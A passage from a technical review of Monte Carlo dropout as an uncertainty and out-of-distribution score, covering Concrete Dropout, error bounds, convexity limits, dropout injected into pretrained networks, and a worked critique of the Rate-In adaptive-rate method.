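One reply to the duplication argument is to let the data determine the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, describe the problem with a fixed rate: a network can then reduce its variance only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. They make the rate of each layer a quantity that training can adjust. For this they need a part of the KL term that the earlier derivation could ignore because it is constant when the rate is fixed. For a layer with $K$ input units, the KL term is approximately proportional to

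$$\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\|M\|^2 - K\,\mathcal{H}(p), \qquad \mathcal{H}(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so on its own it pushes the dropout rate toward 0.5. The objective divides the whole KL term, including the entropy, by $N$, so this effect weakens as the dataset grows. The rate stays near 0.5 when there is little data, but with more data the prediction error dominates and pushes the rate lower, because random dropping makes the predictions worse.

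Training adjusts quantities by following gradients, but whether a unit is dropped is a yes-or-no event with no gradient. Gal and colleagues therefore replace it with a number between 0 and 1,

$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big(\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big)\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $t$ is a small constant, and the unit keeps a share $1-z$ of its activation. With $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.1$, for example, $u = 0.9$ gives $z \approx 0.9997$ and almost removes the unit, while $u = 0.5$ gives a $z$ of about one in a million. The value of $z$ changes smoothly with $p$, so training can adjust the rate together with the weights.

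They tested this on data from a noisy straight line, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the training set grew from 10 to 10,000 examples, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread of the predictions fell too. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best rate tends to zero as the data grow without limit, but rates of 0.2 to 0.4 are still far from zero for a task as simple as fitting a line to 10,000 points. Osband and colleagues note that nothing guarantees how fast the method approaches exact inference.

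Choosing the dropout rate by the variational objective can also give a bad rate. In *Deep Insights*, Gal trained networks at a range of fixed rates and compared the objective with the log-likelihood on test data. The two agreed well when he assumed a noise precision $\tau$ of 20 or 50. When he assumed a precision of 10, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than without dropout, but the test log-likelihood was worse. He suggests several possible causes, including too little data for the size of the model and an unsuitable prior.

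Another reply is that an OOD score only has to rank inputs, so an error in scale doesn't matter if it is similar for all of them. If every variance is a hundred times too large, the AUROC stays the same, and a threshold set at a percentile of ID scores adjusts automatically. In the table of protein families, however, the error varies widely. The dropout variance is about 90,000 times the exact one for family A, about 80 times for family B and zero for family C. Learning a single dropout rate would leave the order of the families reversed, because the dropout variance in that model is proportional to $(N/(N+1))^2$ at every rate, where $N$ is the size of the family.

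### Sensitivity and prediction error

Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, justify the variance without Bayesian assumptions. They treat it as a measure of how sensitive the output is to small disturbances inside the network, which makes sense even if training didn't involve dropout. Let $Z$ be the prediction in one stochastic pass, $Y$ the true target and $C = |\mathbb{E}[Z]-Y|$ the error of the mean prediction. For any margin $t$ greater than $C$, they show that

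$$P\big(|Z-Y|\ge t\big) \le \frac{\mathbb{V}[Z]}{(t-C)^2}.$$

The distance from $Z$ to the target is at most $Z$'s distance from the mean prediction plus $C$. A pass can therefore miss the target by at least $t$ only if it lands at least $t-C$ from the mean prediction. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of this is at most $\mathbb{V}[Z]/(t-C)^2$.

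Suppose a complex has a dropout variance of 0.04. The table shows the bound on the probability that the prediction from a dropout pass differs from the true affinity by at least 1 unit.

| Error of the mean prediction, $C$ | Bound for $t = 1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 4, so no information |
| 3 | does not apply |

A small variance implies that large errors are rare when $C = 0.1$, but not when $C = 3$. In the second case, the predictions are stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, but their mean is 3 units off. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 99% of the passes therefore miss by 1 unit or more.

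The user can't tell which row applies, because computing $C$ requires the true target. Mi and colleagues acknowledge this and use $\mathbb{V}[Z]$ alone as a rough substitute for the full bound. They also recommend "tolerable" disturbances, meaning ones that leave $C$ small. If $f(x)$ is the ordinary prediction with dropout off, then

$$C \le \big|\mathbb{E}[Z]-f(x)\big| + \big|f(x)-Y\big|.$$

The first part is the shift that dropout causes in the mean prediction. The user can measure this shift on any input and reduce it by lowering the dropout rate. The second part is the error of the ordinary prediction, which the dropout rate does not affect.

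When dropout is applied directly before a linear output, the mean over all possible passes equals the ordinary prediction, so the first part is zero and $C$ is exactly the error that the user wanted to estimate. The theorem takes this error as given and describes how the stochastic passes scatter around it. The bound can be informative on ID inputs, where $C$ is usually small because the network is accurate, but $C$ may be large on the OOD inputs for which the user needs the score.

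The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large variance loosens it without implying that the ordinary prediction is bad. For example, two thinned networks that predict 4 and 8 have a mean of 6, which may be exactly right. The theorem does not refer to the training data, so it gives a conditional argument for using the variance to predict error but no reason to expect the variance to detect shift. Whether the variance tracks error in practice has to be tested, and Mi and colleagues did so mainly with dropout added after training.

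### Small activations and input scale

Under the closed form for dropout before a linear output, an input gets a low score whenever the products of its activations and their weights are all small, even if the input is novel. With the weights $(1, -1, 2)$ from the earlier example and a dropout rate of 0.5, an input with activations $(0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$ has a variance of $0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09$, compared with 6 and 25 for the two inputs in that example.

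Unfamiliar inputs can easily produce small activations in a ReLU network, because a unit tends to become active when it receives patterns that were useful during training. An input with few of those patterns may leave most units at or near zero. If all of them are at zero, dropping units changes nothing, so every stochastic pass returns the same constant $b$ and the variance is zero.

The inputs that a detector accepts also form a simple shape in this case. In the example, a variance below a threshold $c$ means that

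$$h_1^2 + h_2^2 + 4h_3^2 < c,$$

which describes the inside of an ellipsoid centred on the zero vector. The training data influence the ellipsoid's shape through the weights, but its centre is always at zero. If the training embeddings cluster around $(2, 1, 0.5)$, with a variance of 6, an embedding at $(-2, -1, -0.5)$ has exactly the same score. That embedding is impossible if the layer uses ReLU, which never gives negative activations, but $(0, 0, 1.22)$ is possible and also scores about 6, although it has little in common with the training cluster.

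The variance also depends on the scale of the input. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number $k$ multiplies the activations of every layer by $k$, whichever units dropout removes. Each prediction is therefore multiplied by $k$, and the variance of the predictions by $k^2$. For example, doubling every pixel value in an image quadruples the variance. A detector that flags high variance would tend to flag unusually bright images and accept unusually dark ones, even if both are equally rare in the training data.

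With biases, the relation is no longer exact, but it usually holds approximately for inputs large enough that the biases hardly matter. This probably contributed to the growing spread of the ReLU networks' predictions on the carbon dioxide data. Tanh units can't grow in this way because their activations stay between −1 and 1. With output weights $(1, -1, 2)$ and a dropout rate of 0.5, dropout before the output gives a tanh network a variance of at most 6, however far the input lies from the training data.

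Some networks rescale their activations to a standard size, which weakens or removes the effect of input scale. Using the relative variance also removes this effect in a network without biases, but a bright image and a dark copy of it then get the same score, so the score can't be used to detect a shift in brightness.

### Gaps between clusters of training data

An unfamiliar input can also lie between groups of familiar ones. For instance, a model may be trained on light and heavy molecules but none of intermediate weight. Ideally, the variance would be higher in the gap than at either group, but this is mathematically impossible for some networks.

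Foong and colleagues prove that the variance of dropout predictions is a convex function of the input in a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer, when dropout applies to the hidden units and not to the inputs. On a straight line between two inputs, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If it is 0.2 at an input in one cluster and 0.3 at an input in another, it is at most 0.3 everywhere on the line between them.

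The dropout variance is a convex function of the input, which follows from its closed form. Each hidden unit computes $\max(0, a_j(x))$, where $a_j(x)$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The square of this function is convex because it is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other. The variance is a sum of these squares with positive coefficients, $\frac{p}{1-p}w_j^2$, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

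For example, a network with one input $x$, two hidden units that compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, output weights of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5 predicts $|x|$ with a variance of $x^2$. If the training data form clusters at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the variance is 1 at each cluster and 0 halfway between them, so the middle of the gap gets the lowest out-of-distribution score.

The limit comes from dropping units independently. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) compares models that treat the output weights as independent with one that allows them to be correlated. Only the correlated model shows extra uncertainty in the gap between the two clusters, even though its hidden layer is fixed. Correlations can add negative terms to the variance, so it can be low at both clusters and higher between them.

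Exact Bayesian inference doesn't share this limit. Foong and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on two clusters of points in a plane. They approximated the exact posterior with a Gaussian process and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. Both gave a clearly larger variance between the clusters than near them, while dropout's variance was no larger in the gap than at the data. When they skipped ordinary training and fitted the dropout variance directly to a target curve with a peak in the middle, the best fit they found was almost flat.

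These results matter most for problems with few input features. With hundreds of features, a new input rarely falls inside the convex hull of the training examples, so convexity alone rules out less.

Convexity also doesn't hold in general for deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that dropout networks with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function simultaneously over a bounded region, at any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if two units in the second hidden layer contribute $s(x)$ and $-s(x)$ to the output, they cancel in the mean prediction but add $\frac{2p}{1-p}s(x)^2$ to the variance. The first hidden layer can make $s(x)$ peak in a gap. The full proof also requires the noise from dropout in the earlier layer to be small, which is possible if the network is wide enough.

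The result for deeper networks fails if dropout also applies to the inputs. Suppose two familiar inputs differ in a single feature, and the network correctly predicts means of 4 and 8 for them. At a dropout rate of 0.1, one pass in ten drops that feature, which makes the two inputs identical. The average prediction in those passes is therefore the same for both inputs and at least 2 units away from one of the means, so at least one input has a prediction variance of 0.4 or more. More depth or training data can't remove this variance, so a detector may flag a familiar input.

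Even without dropout on the inputs, a deep network that could represent a peak in the gap may not learn one. Foong and colleagues trained deeper networks on the same two clusters and compared their standard deviations with those of the Gaussian process at 300 points along the line joining the clusters. The dropout networks were often overconfident by a factor of about ten in the gap and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. They also started variational training from weights that already gave a suitable peak between the clusters. Further training removed the peak, which suggests that the training objective is at least partly the cause.

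## Adding dropout to a model trained without it

Many released regression models have no dropout layers, or only one near the output. A user can still compute a dropout score for such a model by inserting dropout layers at prediction time without changing the weights, which is called injected dropout. This is useful when retraining isn't an option. Mi and colleagues give the examples of released models whose training data are unavailable and models that have already been pruned or compressed. The user has to choose where to insert the layers and what dropout rate to use, and the score depends heavily on both choices. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the retrofit as "simply enabling dropout at inference", which is enough only if the model already contains dropout layers.

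### The useful range of dropout rates

Ordinary training penalises errors in a prediction but not the size of the contributions that add up to it. Suppose a network's last layer predicts 6 from two units. Contributions of 3 and 3 fit the data as well as contributions of 50 and −44, so apart from any weight decay, nothing in the training loss favours the first pair. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the closed form gives the first pair a variance of $(9+9)/9 = 2$ and the second a variance of $(2500+1936)/9 \approx 493$. Training with dropout would have added this variance to the error and pushed the weights away from the second solution.

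The Bayesian interpretation doesn't carry over to injected dropout, because it describes weights that minimise the dropout training objective, but the sensitivity interpretation does.

In the example, the mean over all passes is still 6 because the dropout sits directly before a linear output. If non-linear layers follow the dropout, the mean prediction can change as well. For instance, a ReLU unit with incoming contributions of 4 and −5 ordinarily has an activation of $\max(0, -1) = 0$. Under dropout, the unit becomes active whenever a pass drops the −5 and keeps the 4. This happens with probability $p(1-p)$ and gives an activation of $4/(1-p)$, so the average activation is $4p$, which is 0.04 at a dropout rate of 0.01 and 2 at a rate of 0.5. A network trained with dropout can adjust its later layers to such shifts, but in a network trained without it, they accumulate from layer to layer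 and the error rises.

How fast the error rises depends on the network. In *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023) compared injected dropout with ordinary MC dropout on eight small datasets from the UCI repository, on subjects such as house prices, concrete and wine quality. They tested 15 dropout rates from 0.001 to 0.5 on networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units. Injected dropout was more accurate on average, because networks this small underfit when they are also trained with dropout. This setup favours injection, since dropping hidden units before a linear output leaves the mean over all passes unchanged.

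Ledda and colleagues then turned to crowd counting, where a much deeper network estimates the density of people at each point of an image, and the sum of these densities is the head count. They inserted dropout before every convolutional layer except the first. With the same range of rates, the error grew exponentially, so they used only ten rates between 0.001 and 0.01. Even within that range, the error rose with the rate on three of the five benchmarks.

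Very low rates have a different problem. If the effects of removing different units roughly add up, then for small $p$

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) \approx p\sum_j \Delta_j(x)^2,$$

where $\Delta_j(x)$ is the change in the prediction when unit $j$ alone is missing. Halving the rate halves every variance and keeps the inputs in the same order, so a small spread does no harm to the ranking in itself. But the user has to estimate the variance from a limited number of passes. In a layer of 50 units with a rate of 0.001, about 95% of passes drop nothing at all. Eight passes then have a 67% chance of being identical, which makes the score exactly zero. Large image networks have so many units that nearly every pass drops some of them, which probably helps to explain why such low rates are workable in crowd counting.

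*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) notes that the usable dropout rate has a lower and an upper limit in networks trained with dropout too. Ledda and colleagues argue that the range is much narrower when dropout is added to a network trained without it, because the error starts to climb at lower dropout rates.

### Tests on super-resolution and depth

Mi and colleagues tested injected dropout on three networks that predict a number for every pixel. Two of them, SRResNet and SRGAN, perform super-resolution, reconstructing a detailed image from a low-resolution one. SRGAN's training loss, unlike SRResNet's, also rewards images that a second network classifies as real. The third network, FCRN, estimates the distance to each point in a photograph. Mi and colleagues used its released weights and tested it on NYU Depth V2, a dataset of indoor scenes.

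They inserted a single dropout layer at one of four locations in the super-resolution networks or one of two in FCRN, and tested rates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. For super-resolution, they compared the results with MC dropout, ensembles of up to eight networks, and a network trained by maximum likelihood to output its own variance. For FCRN, MC dropout was the only method requiring retraining that they compared against.

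One of their measures is the correlation between the variance and the absolute error, either over pixels or over whole images after averaging. Another is the sparsification error. To compute it, they discard a growing share of the pixels, highest scores first, and track the average error of the rest. They then repeat this with the pixels ordered by true error, highest first, which is the best possible order. The sparsification error is the area between the two curves, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

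Suppose four pixels have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 6, which average 3. Discarding the worst pixel lowers the average error to 2. If the score selects the pixel with error 2 instead, discarding it raises the average error to 3.33.

The table gives the results for the largest number of passes or networks. For MC dropout, it shows the version that scores the errors of the original model's predictions, as is done for injected dropout.

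| Network | Method | Pixel correlation | Image correlation | Pixel sparsification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SRGAN** | Injected dropout | 0.376 | 0.882 | 0.141 |
| | MC dropout | 0.390 | 0.943 | 0.131 |
| | Ensemble | 0.326 | 0.694 | 0.144 |
| | Likelihood training | 0.393 | 0.484 | 0.137 |
| **SRResNet** | Injected dropout | 0.303 | 0.404 | 0.155 |
| | MC dropout | 0.309 | 0.379 | 0.152 |
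| | Ensemble | 0.206 | 0.048 | 0.185 |
| | Likelihood training | 0.393 | 0.622 | 0.133 |
| **FCRN** | Injected dropout | 0.284 | 0.677 | 0.135 |
| | MC dropout | 0.134 | 0.471 | 0.193 |

On the super-resolution networks, injected dropout did nearly as well as MC dropout and better than the ensembles, without retraining. Likelihood training was clearly better on SRResNet. The image correlations are weaker evidence than the pixel correlations because the test set, Set14, has only 14 images.

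The comparison on FCRN favors injected dropout. The released model was trained with dropout only before its last convolutional layer, so MC dropout had to use that layer, while injected dropout could use intermediate ones. Mi and colleagues expect that retraining with dropout in the intermediate layers would give MC dropout a correlation comparable to that of injected dropout. The results also use each method's best settings, which require true targets to find.

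Other perturbations worked better than dropout on some networks. Adding Gaussian noise to FCRN's activations gave a slightly higher pixel correlation, 0.288, and rotating and flipping SRGAN's input gave 0.394. Using more passes mainly improved the pixel correlation. On SRGAN, going from 8 to 32 passes raised injected dropout's pixel correlation from 0.323 to 0.376 but left the image correlation almost unchanged, because averaging over an image already removes most of the sampling noise.

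The choice of layer made a large difference. In all three networks, injected dropout gave the highest correlations in intermediate layers where it barely raised the loss. Mi and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since losing one unit does little damage when others carry similar information. They suggest choosing a location and rate that worsen performance by less than 20%, which is practical because it requires only labelled ID data. But a small increase in loss doesn't guarantee a useful score. Dropout before FCRN's last layer should hardly change the average prediction, yet its pixel correlation was only 0.134.

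### A fixed rate on other depth models

*Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis, 2025) shows how unreliable injected dropout can be without this kind of tuning. It applies dropout to already trained depth networks, always with a rate of 0.2 and eight passes. Monodepth2 is a convolutional network, and MonoViT is a transformer, in which each part of the image can use information from every other part. Both were trained on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, using either video from one camera or pairs of images from two. Hornauer and colleagues took the Monodepth2 weights for KITTI from another research group, but trained MonoViT themselves and also trained Monodepth2 on NYU Depth V2.

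Their random gain measure compares discarding pixels by score with discarding them at random. A gain of zero means the score is no better than chance, and a negative gain means it is worse. In the example with four pixels, discarding the pixel with error 2 gives a gain of $3 - 3.33 = -0.33$. The table shows the gain in relative depth error.

| Model and training data | Injected dropout | MC dropout |
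|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, KITTI, one camera | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| MonoViT, KITTI, one camera | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| MonoViT, KITTI, two cameras | −0.029 | 0.020 |
| Monodepth2, NYU | 0.000 | 0.002 |

Injected dropout beat MC dropout in the first two cases, was not useful on NYU, and was worse than chance for MonoViT with two cameras. In one NYU scene, the largest errors were around some garbage bags, where the dropout variance was low. The variance was highest at a painting. Hornauer and colleagues propose another score, based on how the network's gradients respond when its predictions for an image and its mirror image differ. That score had a gain between 0.022 and 0.029 in all four cases.

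Mi and colleagues got a useful signal on the same indoor dataset after choosing the best layer and rate for FCRN. The networks differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a fixed rate of 0.2 may be too high for some of these models. That is 20 times the highest rate Ledda and colleagues chose for crowd counting.

These experiments all test error prediction on inputs similar to the training data. Mi and colleagues found high variance in finely detailed areas and at large distances, where depth and super-resolution networks make large errors even on in-distribution images. A score can be good at finding such pixels and still fail to separate in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones.

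*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis, 2023) tested MC dropout for detecting distribution shift in depth models. It averaged the dropout variance over each image and measured the AUROC of this score for eight combinations of network and shifted test set. The AUROC ranged from 0.881, for an indoor model shown outdoor scenes, to 0.255, for a street-scene model shown indoor ones. In the second case, the indoor images usually had lower variance than the street scenes. The paper did not test dropout added to a model trained without it, but if a network trained with dropout can rank images in the wrong order this consistently, there is little reason to assume that one trained without it would rank them correctly.

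### Rescaling the variance

Because injected dropout often requires a very low rate, its variance can be far smaller than the squared error it is supposed to predict. Ledda and colleagues measure the mismatch with the negative log-likelihood, which for an input with error $\epsilon$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2,$$

apart from a constant. For a given error, it is lowest when $\sigma^2 = \epsilon^2$. With an error of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 gives about −0.19, while a variance of 0.0001 gives about 1,245.

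Their remedy is to multiply every variance by a constant $C$. Averaging the expression over $N$ validation inputs, with $C\sigma_n^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$, and setting its derivative with respect to $C$ to zero gives

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\epsilon_n^2}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

Suppose three validation inputs have squared errors of 0.04, 0.25 and 1.00 and variances of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. The ratios of squared error to variance are 40, 125 and 200, so their mean, $C$, is about 122, and the scaled variances are 0.12, 0.24 and 0.61. A single near-zero variance can distort $C$. A fourth input with a squared error of 0.04 and a variance of 0.00001 has a ratio of 4,000 and would raise $C$ to about 1,091. This is most likely at low dropout rates with few passes, where some estimated variances are close to zero by chance.

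In both sets of experiments, rescaling greatly improved the log-likelihood at the lowest rates. But it didn't always make the variances well calibrated, so that, for example, intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contain about 90%. Ledda and colleagues average the gap between intended and actual coverage over many interval sizes, which gives 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5. On most of the crowd-counting benchmarks, this average was above 0.3 after rescaling. They reduced it by adjusting $C$ until the excess and the shortfall in coverage balanced out, which slightly worsened the log-likelihood.

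The constant does not affect OOD detection, because multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the AUROC unchanged and moves a percentile threshold along with the scores. It may not fix calibration on OOD inputs either, because it comes from ID validation data. If errors on a new protein family are ten times larger than on the validation data but the variances stay the same, the rescaled variances are too small by a factor of 100.

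The dropout rate, on the other hand, can change the order. Suppose that removing one particular unit changes the prediction for input A by 1, while the prediction for input B changes by 3, but only if two particular units are missing together. Without the usual rescaling of activations, the variances are $p(1-p)$ for A and $9p^2(1-p^2)$ for B:

| Dropout rate | Variance for A | Variance for B |
|---|---|---|
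| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.69 |

Input A looks less familiar at the low rate and input B at the high one. Moving the dropout to another layer can have a similar effect, because it changes which units can be dropped. *Rate-In* (2024) reports that the same rate has quite different effects in different layers, and that the second, decoding half of an image segmentation network is more sensitive than the first half. The constant $C$ can therefore affect the ranking only indirectly, by changing which rate has the best log-likelihood once the size of the variance no longer matters.

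*Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026), a paper on brain tumour segmentation, cites Ledda and colleagues to justify injecting dropout into pretrained segmentation models. Segmentation classifies each pixel, but Ledda and colleagues tested only regression and left classification to future work.

### Protein language models

Injected dropout can also improve the predictions themselves. In *Protein Language Model Zero-Shot Fitness Predictions are Improved by Inference-only Dropout*, Ravuri and Lawrence (2025) tested it on ESM2, a family of models trained without dropout to predict the amino acids in protein sequences. For each position in a sequence, ESM2 outputs a log-probability for every possible amino acid. Ravuri and Lawrence add these up to estimate the protein's fitness, meaning a measured property such as its stability. The result is a single continuous number, though ESM2 isn't a regression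 model in the usual sense because it was never trained on fitness values.

In one study, researchers inserted dropout between the layer that turns amino acids into vectors and the transformer layers, then averaged the output over 100 passes. On 50 protein families, this improved the median rank correlation with measured fitness for every model size, with the largest gain for the 35-million-parameter model. A dropout rate of 0.1 worked well throughout. The 150-million-parameter model also needed dropout in the first fifth of its transformer layers, and the 15-billion-parameter model needed it in the first third.

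Since the fitness estimate is a plain sum, averaging the outputs gives the same result as averaging the estimates from each pass. The experiment therefore tests the mean $\bar{y}$, while a dropout score uses the variance $s^2$. Ravuri and Lawrence think the fitness estimate may partly reflect how unfamiliar a sequence is, but they did not test whether the estimate or its spread over passes separates familiar proteins from unfamiliar ones.

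The result shows that a network trained without dropout can tolerate a dropout rate ten times the highest one used for crowd counting. The placement of the dropout layers may explain part of the difference. Most of the ESM2 models had a single dropout layer near the input, while the crowd-counting network had one before almost every convolutional layer, so the disturbances accumulated from layer to layer.

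## Adapting the dropout rate to each input

A dropout rate that barely affects one layer can severely disrupt another, and the effect also differs between inputs. Rate-In therefore chooses a separate rate for each layer and each input at prediction time. It adjusts each rate until dropout removes a set share of the information in the layer, for example 10%. It needs no labels and works on a network that is already trained. Concrete dropout instead learns its rates during training and then applies the same ones to every input.

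The *Rate-In* paper introduced the method to improve uncertainty estimates for medical images. Graber and colleagues later used it to build an OOD score for GEMS. That score's AUROC was 0.859 on HIV proteases and 0.337 on carbonic anhydrases.

### How the search works

The method measures information as mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent. Let $I(p)$ be the mutual information between a layer's activations before and after dropout at rate $p$, and $I_{\text{full}}$ its value without dropout. The relative information loss is

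$$\delta I(p) = \frac{I_{\text{full}} - I(p)}{I_{\text{full}}}.$$

For each input, Graber and colleagues do the following:

1. Compute $I_{\text{full}}$ for one dropout layer with dropout switched off.
2. Switch on dropout in that layer only, at a rate of 0.3.
3. Run five passes, average the mutual information and compute the loss.
4. Stop if the loss is within 0.02 of the target, 0.1. If it is too large, multiply the rate by 0.9. If it is too small, multiply the rate by 1.1, up to a maximum of 0.9. Then return to step 3, for at most 20 iterations.
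5. Repeat the search for each of the other dropout layers. GEMS has six in total.
6. Switch on dropout in all layers at the rates found and run 30 passes.

Suppose the loss in one layer is 0.18 at a rate of 0.3. The search lowers the rate to 0.27, where the loss is 0.16, then to 0.243, where it is 0.14, and then to 0.219, where it is 0.115. That is close enough to 0.1, so the search stops after four iterations.

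The original version tunes the layers in order and leaves dropout on in the layers it has already tuned. It allows 30 iterations with a tolerance of 0.01. In the main text of *Rate-In*, the method compares a layer's output with that layer's own input, but in the appendix it compares the output with the input to the whole network. The appendix version sometimes failed in a small regression network because the first hidden layer lost so much information that the second missed the target even at a dropout rate of zero.

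Graber and colleagues avoid this failure by tuning each layer's dropout rate with dropout off in the others. But the final passes apply dropout in all six layers at once, so the total disturbance can be much larger than it was when tuning any single layer. If the layers acted one after another and each kept 90% of the information it received, only about 53% would remain.

The search also takes a lot of computation. With six layers, 20 iterations per layer and five passes per iteration, it can require up to 600 stochastic passes per input, before the 30 that produce the score. In the original experiments, the search took about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds on average for a small image and 10 to 36 seconds for a medical scan, with a worst case of 96 seconds. *Rate-In* suggests finding typical rates in advance on training or validation data. Using those rates unchanged would save this time, but the rates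 would no longer adapt to each input.

### Estimating the mutual information

The quantity that the search is supposed to control is infinite in theory. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023) prove in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* that the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer's activations stays infinite under ordinary dropout, unless dropout always blocks the signal completely. They therefore call any finite estimate "infinitely wrong". A network without dropout can pass on a continuous input with unlimited precision, and dropout sometimes removes nothing. With ten units and a rate of 0.1, for example, about 35% of passes keep every unit. The information is infinite in those passes, so the average is infinite too.

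Dropout that multiplies activations by continuous random noise gives a finite value under mild conditions. This wouldn't fix the relative loss, because the reference $I_{\text{full}}$ comes from a network without noise and is still infinite.

Practical estimates are finite because they simplify the activations. *Rate-In* sorts them into bins and counts how often each combination of bins occurs, so the result depends on the bin width. With 100 different inputs and very narrow bins, every activation pattern gets its own combination of bins and the estimate is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, almost regardless of what the network computes. A "10% information loss" therefore partly reflects the estimator, though it may still indicate roughly how strongly dropout disturbs a layer.

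Graber and colleagues use a simpler formula,

$$I(X;Y) \approx -\frac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the activations before and after dropout, taken over all the units in the layer. The formula is exact if the two follow a joint normal distribution. Activations after dropout don't, because many of them are exactly zero.

The formula also responds to how evenly the activations are spread. For a large layer whose activations have mean $m$ and mean square $q$, the definition of dropout gives

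$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)\,m^2/q}.$$

At a dropout rate of 0.1, the estimated information is about 1.02 for a sparse layer in which a quarter of the units have an activation of 4 and the rest are at zero. It is about 0.21 for a more even layer in which half the units have an activation of 3 and half have 5, although dropout removes a tenth of the units from both. Neither pattern is inherently more unfamiliar than the other.

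The weights that connect the layer to the output don't appear in the formula either, so a unit that strongly affects the prediction counts no more than one that hardly affects it. Doubling every activation leaves $\rho$ and the chosen rate unchanged, but quadruples the prediction variance if the layer feeds a linear output. Adapting the rate therefore does not remove the effect of input scale.

A more serious problem is that the formula gives an infinite $I_{\text{full}}$ at a dropout rate of zero, because the activations before and after dropout are identical and $\rho = 1$. Software can avoid this by setting a lower limit on $1-\rho^2$, but Graber and colleagues do not mention one. With a limit of one in a million, a 10% loss would require $1-\rho^2$ to be about $4\times 10^{-6}$. Since $1-\rho^2$ is never smaller than $p$ in the expression above, the rate would have to be at most four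 in a million, but 20 reductions of 10% from a starting rate of 0.3 only lower it to about 0.04.

If the calculation worked this way, nearly every search would run to the limit and end at the same rate, so the method would reduce to MC dropout with a fixed rate of about 0.04. This conclusion comes from the formulas alone, and the software may behave differently. Graber and colleagues record activations around each "dropout-containing module", which could include operations other than dropout. In that case $I_{\text{full}}$ would be finite, but $\rho$ would compare units at the start of the module with units at the end that may have no particular relation to them.

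### The original experiments

*Rate-In* includes only one regression test, on a small synthetic dataset. The inputs are random numbers between −3 and 3, and the targets are their sines plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. The network has two hidden layers of 50 units. It was trained without dropout on 100 examples, and the dropout layers were added afterwards.

The test compares the methods by the average width of their 95% intervals divided by the share of true values inside them. Rate-In had the lowest (best) ratio at every noise level. But intervals that are far too narrow can also have a low ratio. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a correct 95% interval has a width of 3.92 and a ratio of about 4.1. An interval of ±0.1 contains only 8% of the values, yet its ratio is 2.5. A method that used lower dropout rates could therefore get a better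 ratio without being better calibrated.

The regression test also estimates mutual information over a whole batch of inputs, so all of them apparently get the same dropout rates. The test can show a benefit from using different rates in different layers, but not from adapting the rates to each input. All the test inputs also come from the training range.

The classification tests use a ResNet-18 network on three sets of small medical images, with 30 stochastic passes per image. They compare Rate-In with a constant dropout rate and two other schedules, and set Rate-In's target information loss equal to the constant rate. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the average accuracy after discarding a growing share of the most uncertain images.

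| Dataset | No dropout | Rate-In, loss 0.05 | Constant rate, 0.05 | Rate-In, loss 0.20 | Constant rate, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TissueMNIST** | 0.68 | 0.68 (0.84) | 0.53 (0.67) | 0.48 (0.59) | 0.09 (0.25) |
| **PathMNIST** | 0.90 | 0.90 (0.98) | 0.87 (0.96) | 0.75 (0.91) | 0.41 (0.56) |
| **BloodMNIST** | 0.97 | 0.96 (0.99) | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.82 (0.92) | 0.58 (0.75) |

Rate-In preserves accuracy better, but a 20% information loss is not the same as a dropout rate of 0.20, and the search may have settled on dropout rates much lower than 0.20. A constant rate of 0.05 is more accurate on all three datasets than Rate-In with a target loss of 0.20. Comparing the two methods at equal average dropout rates would show how much of the advantage comes from adaptation.

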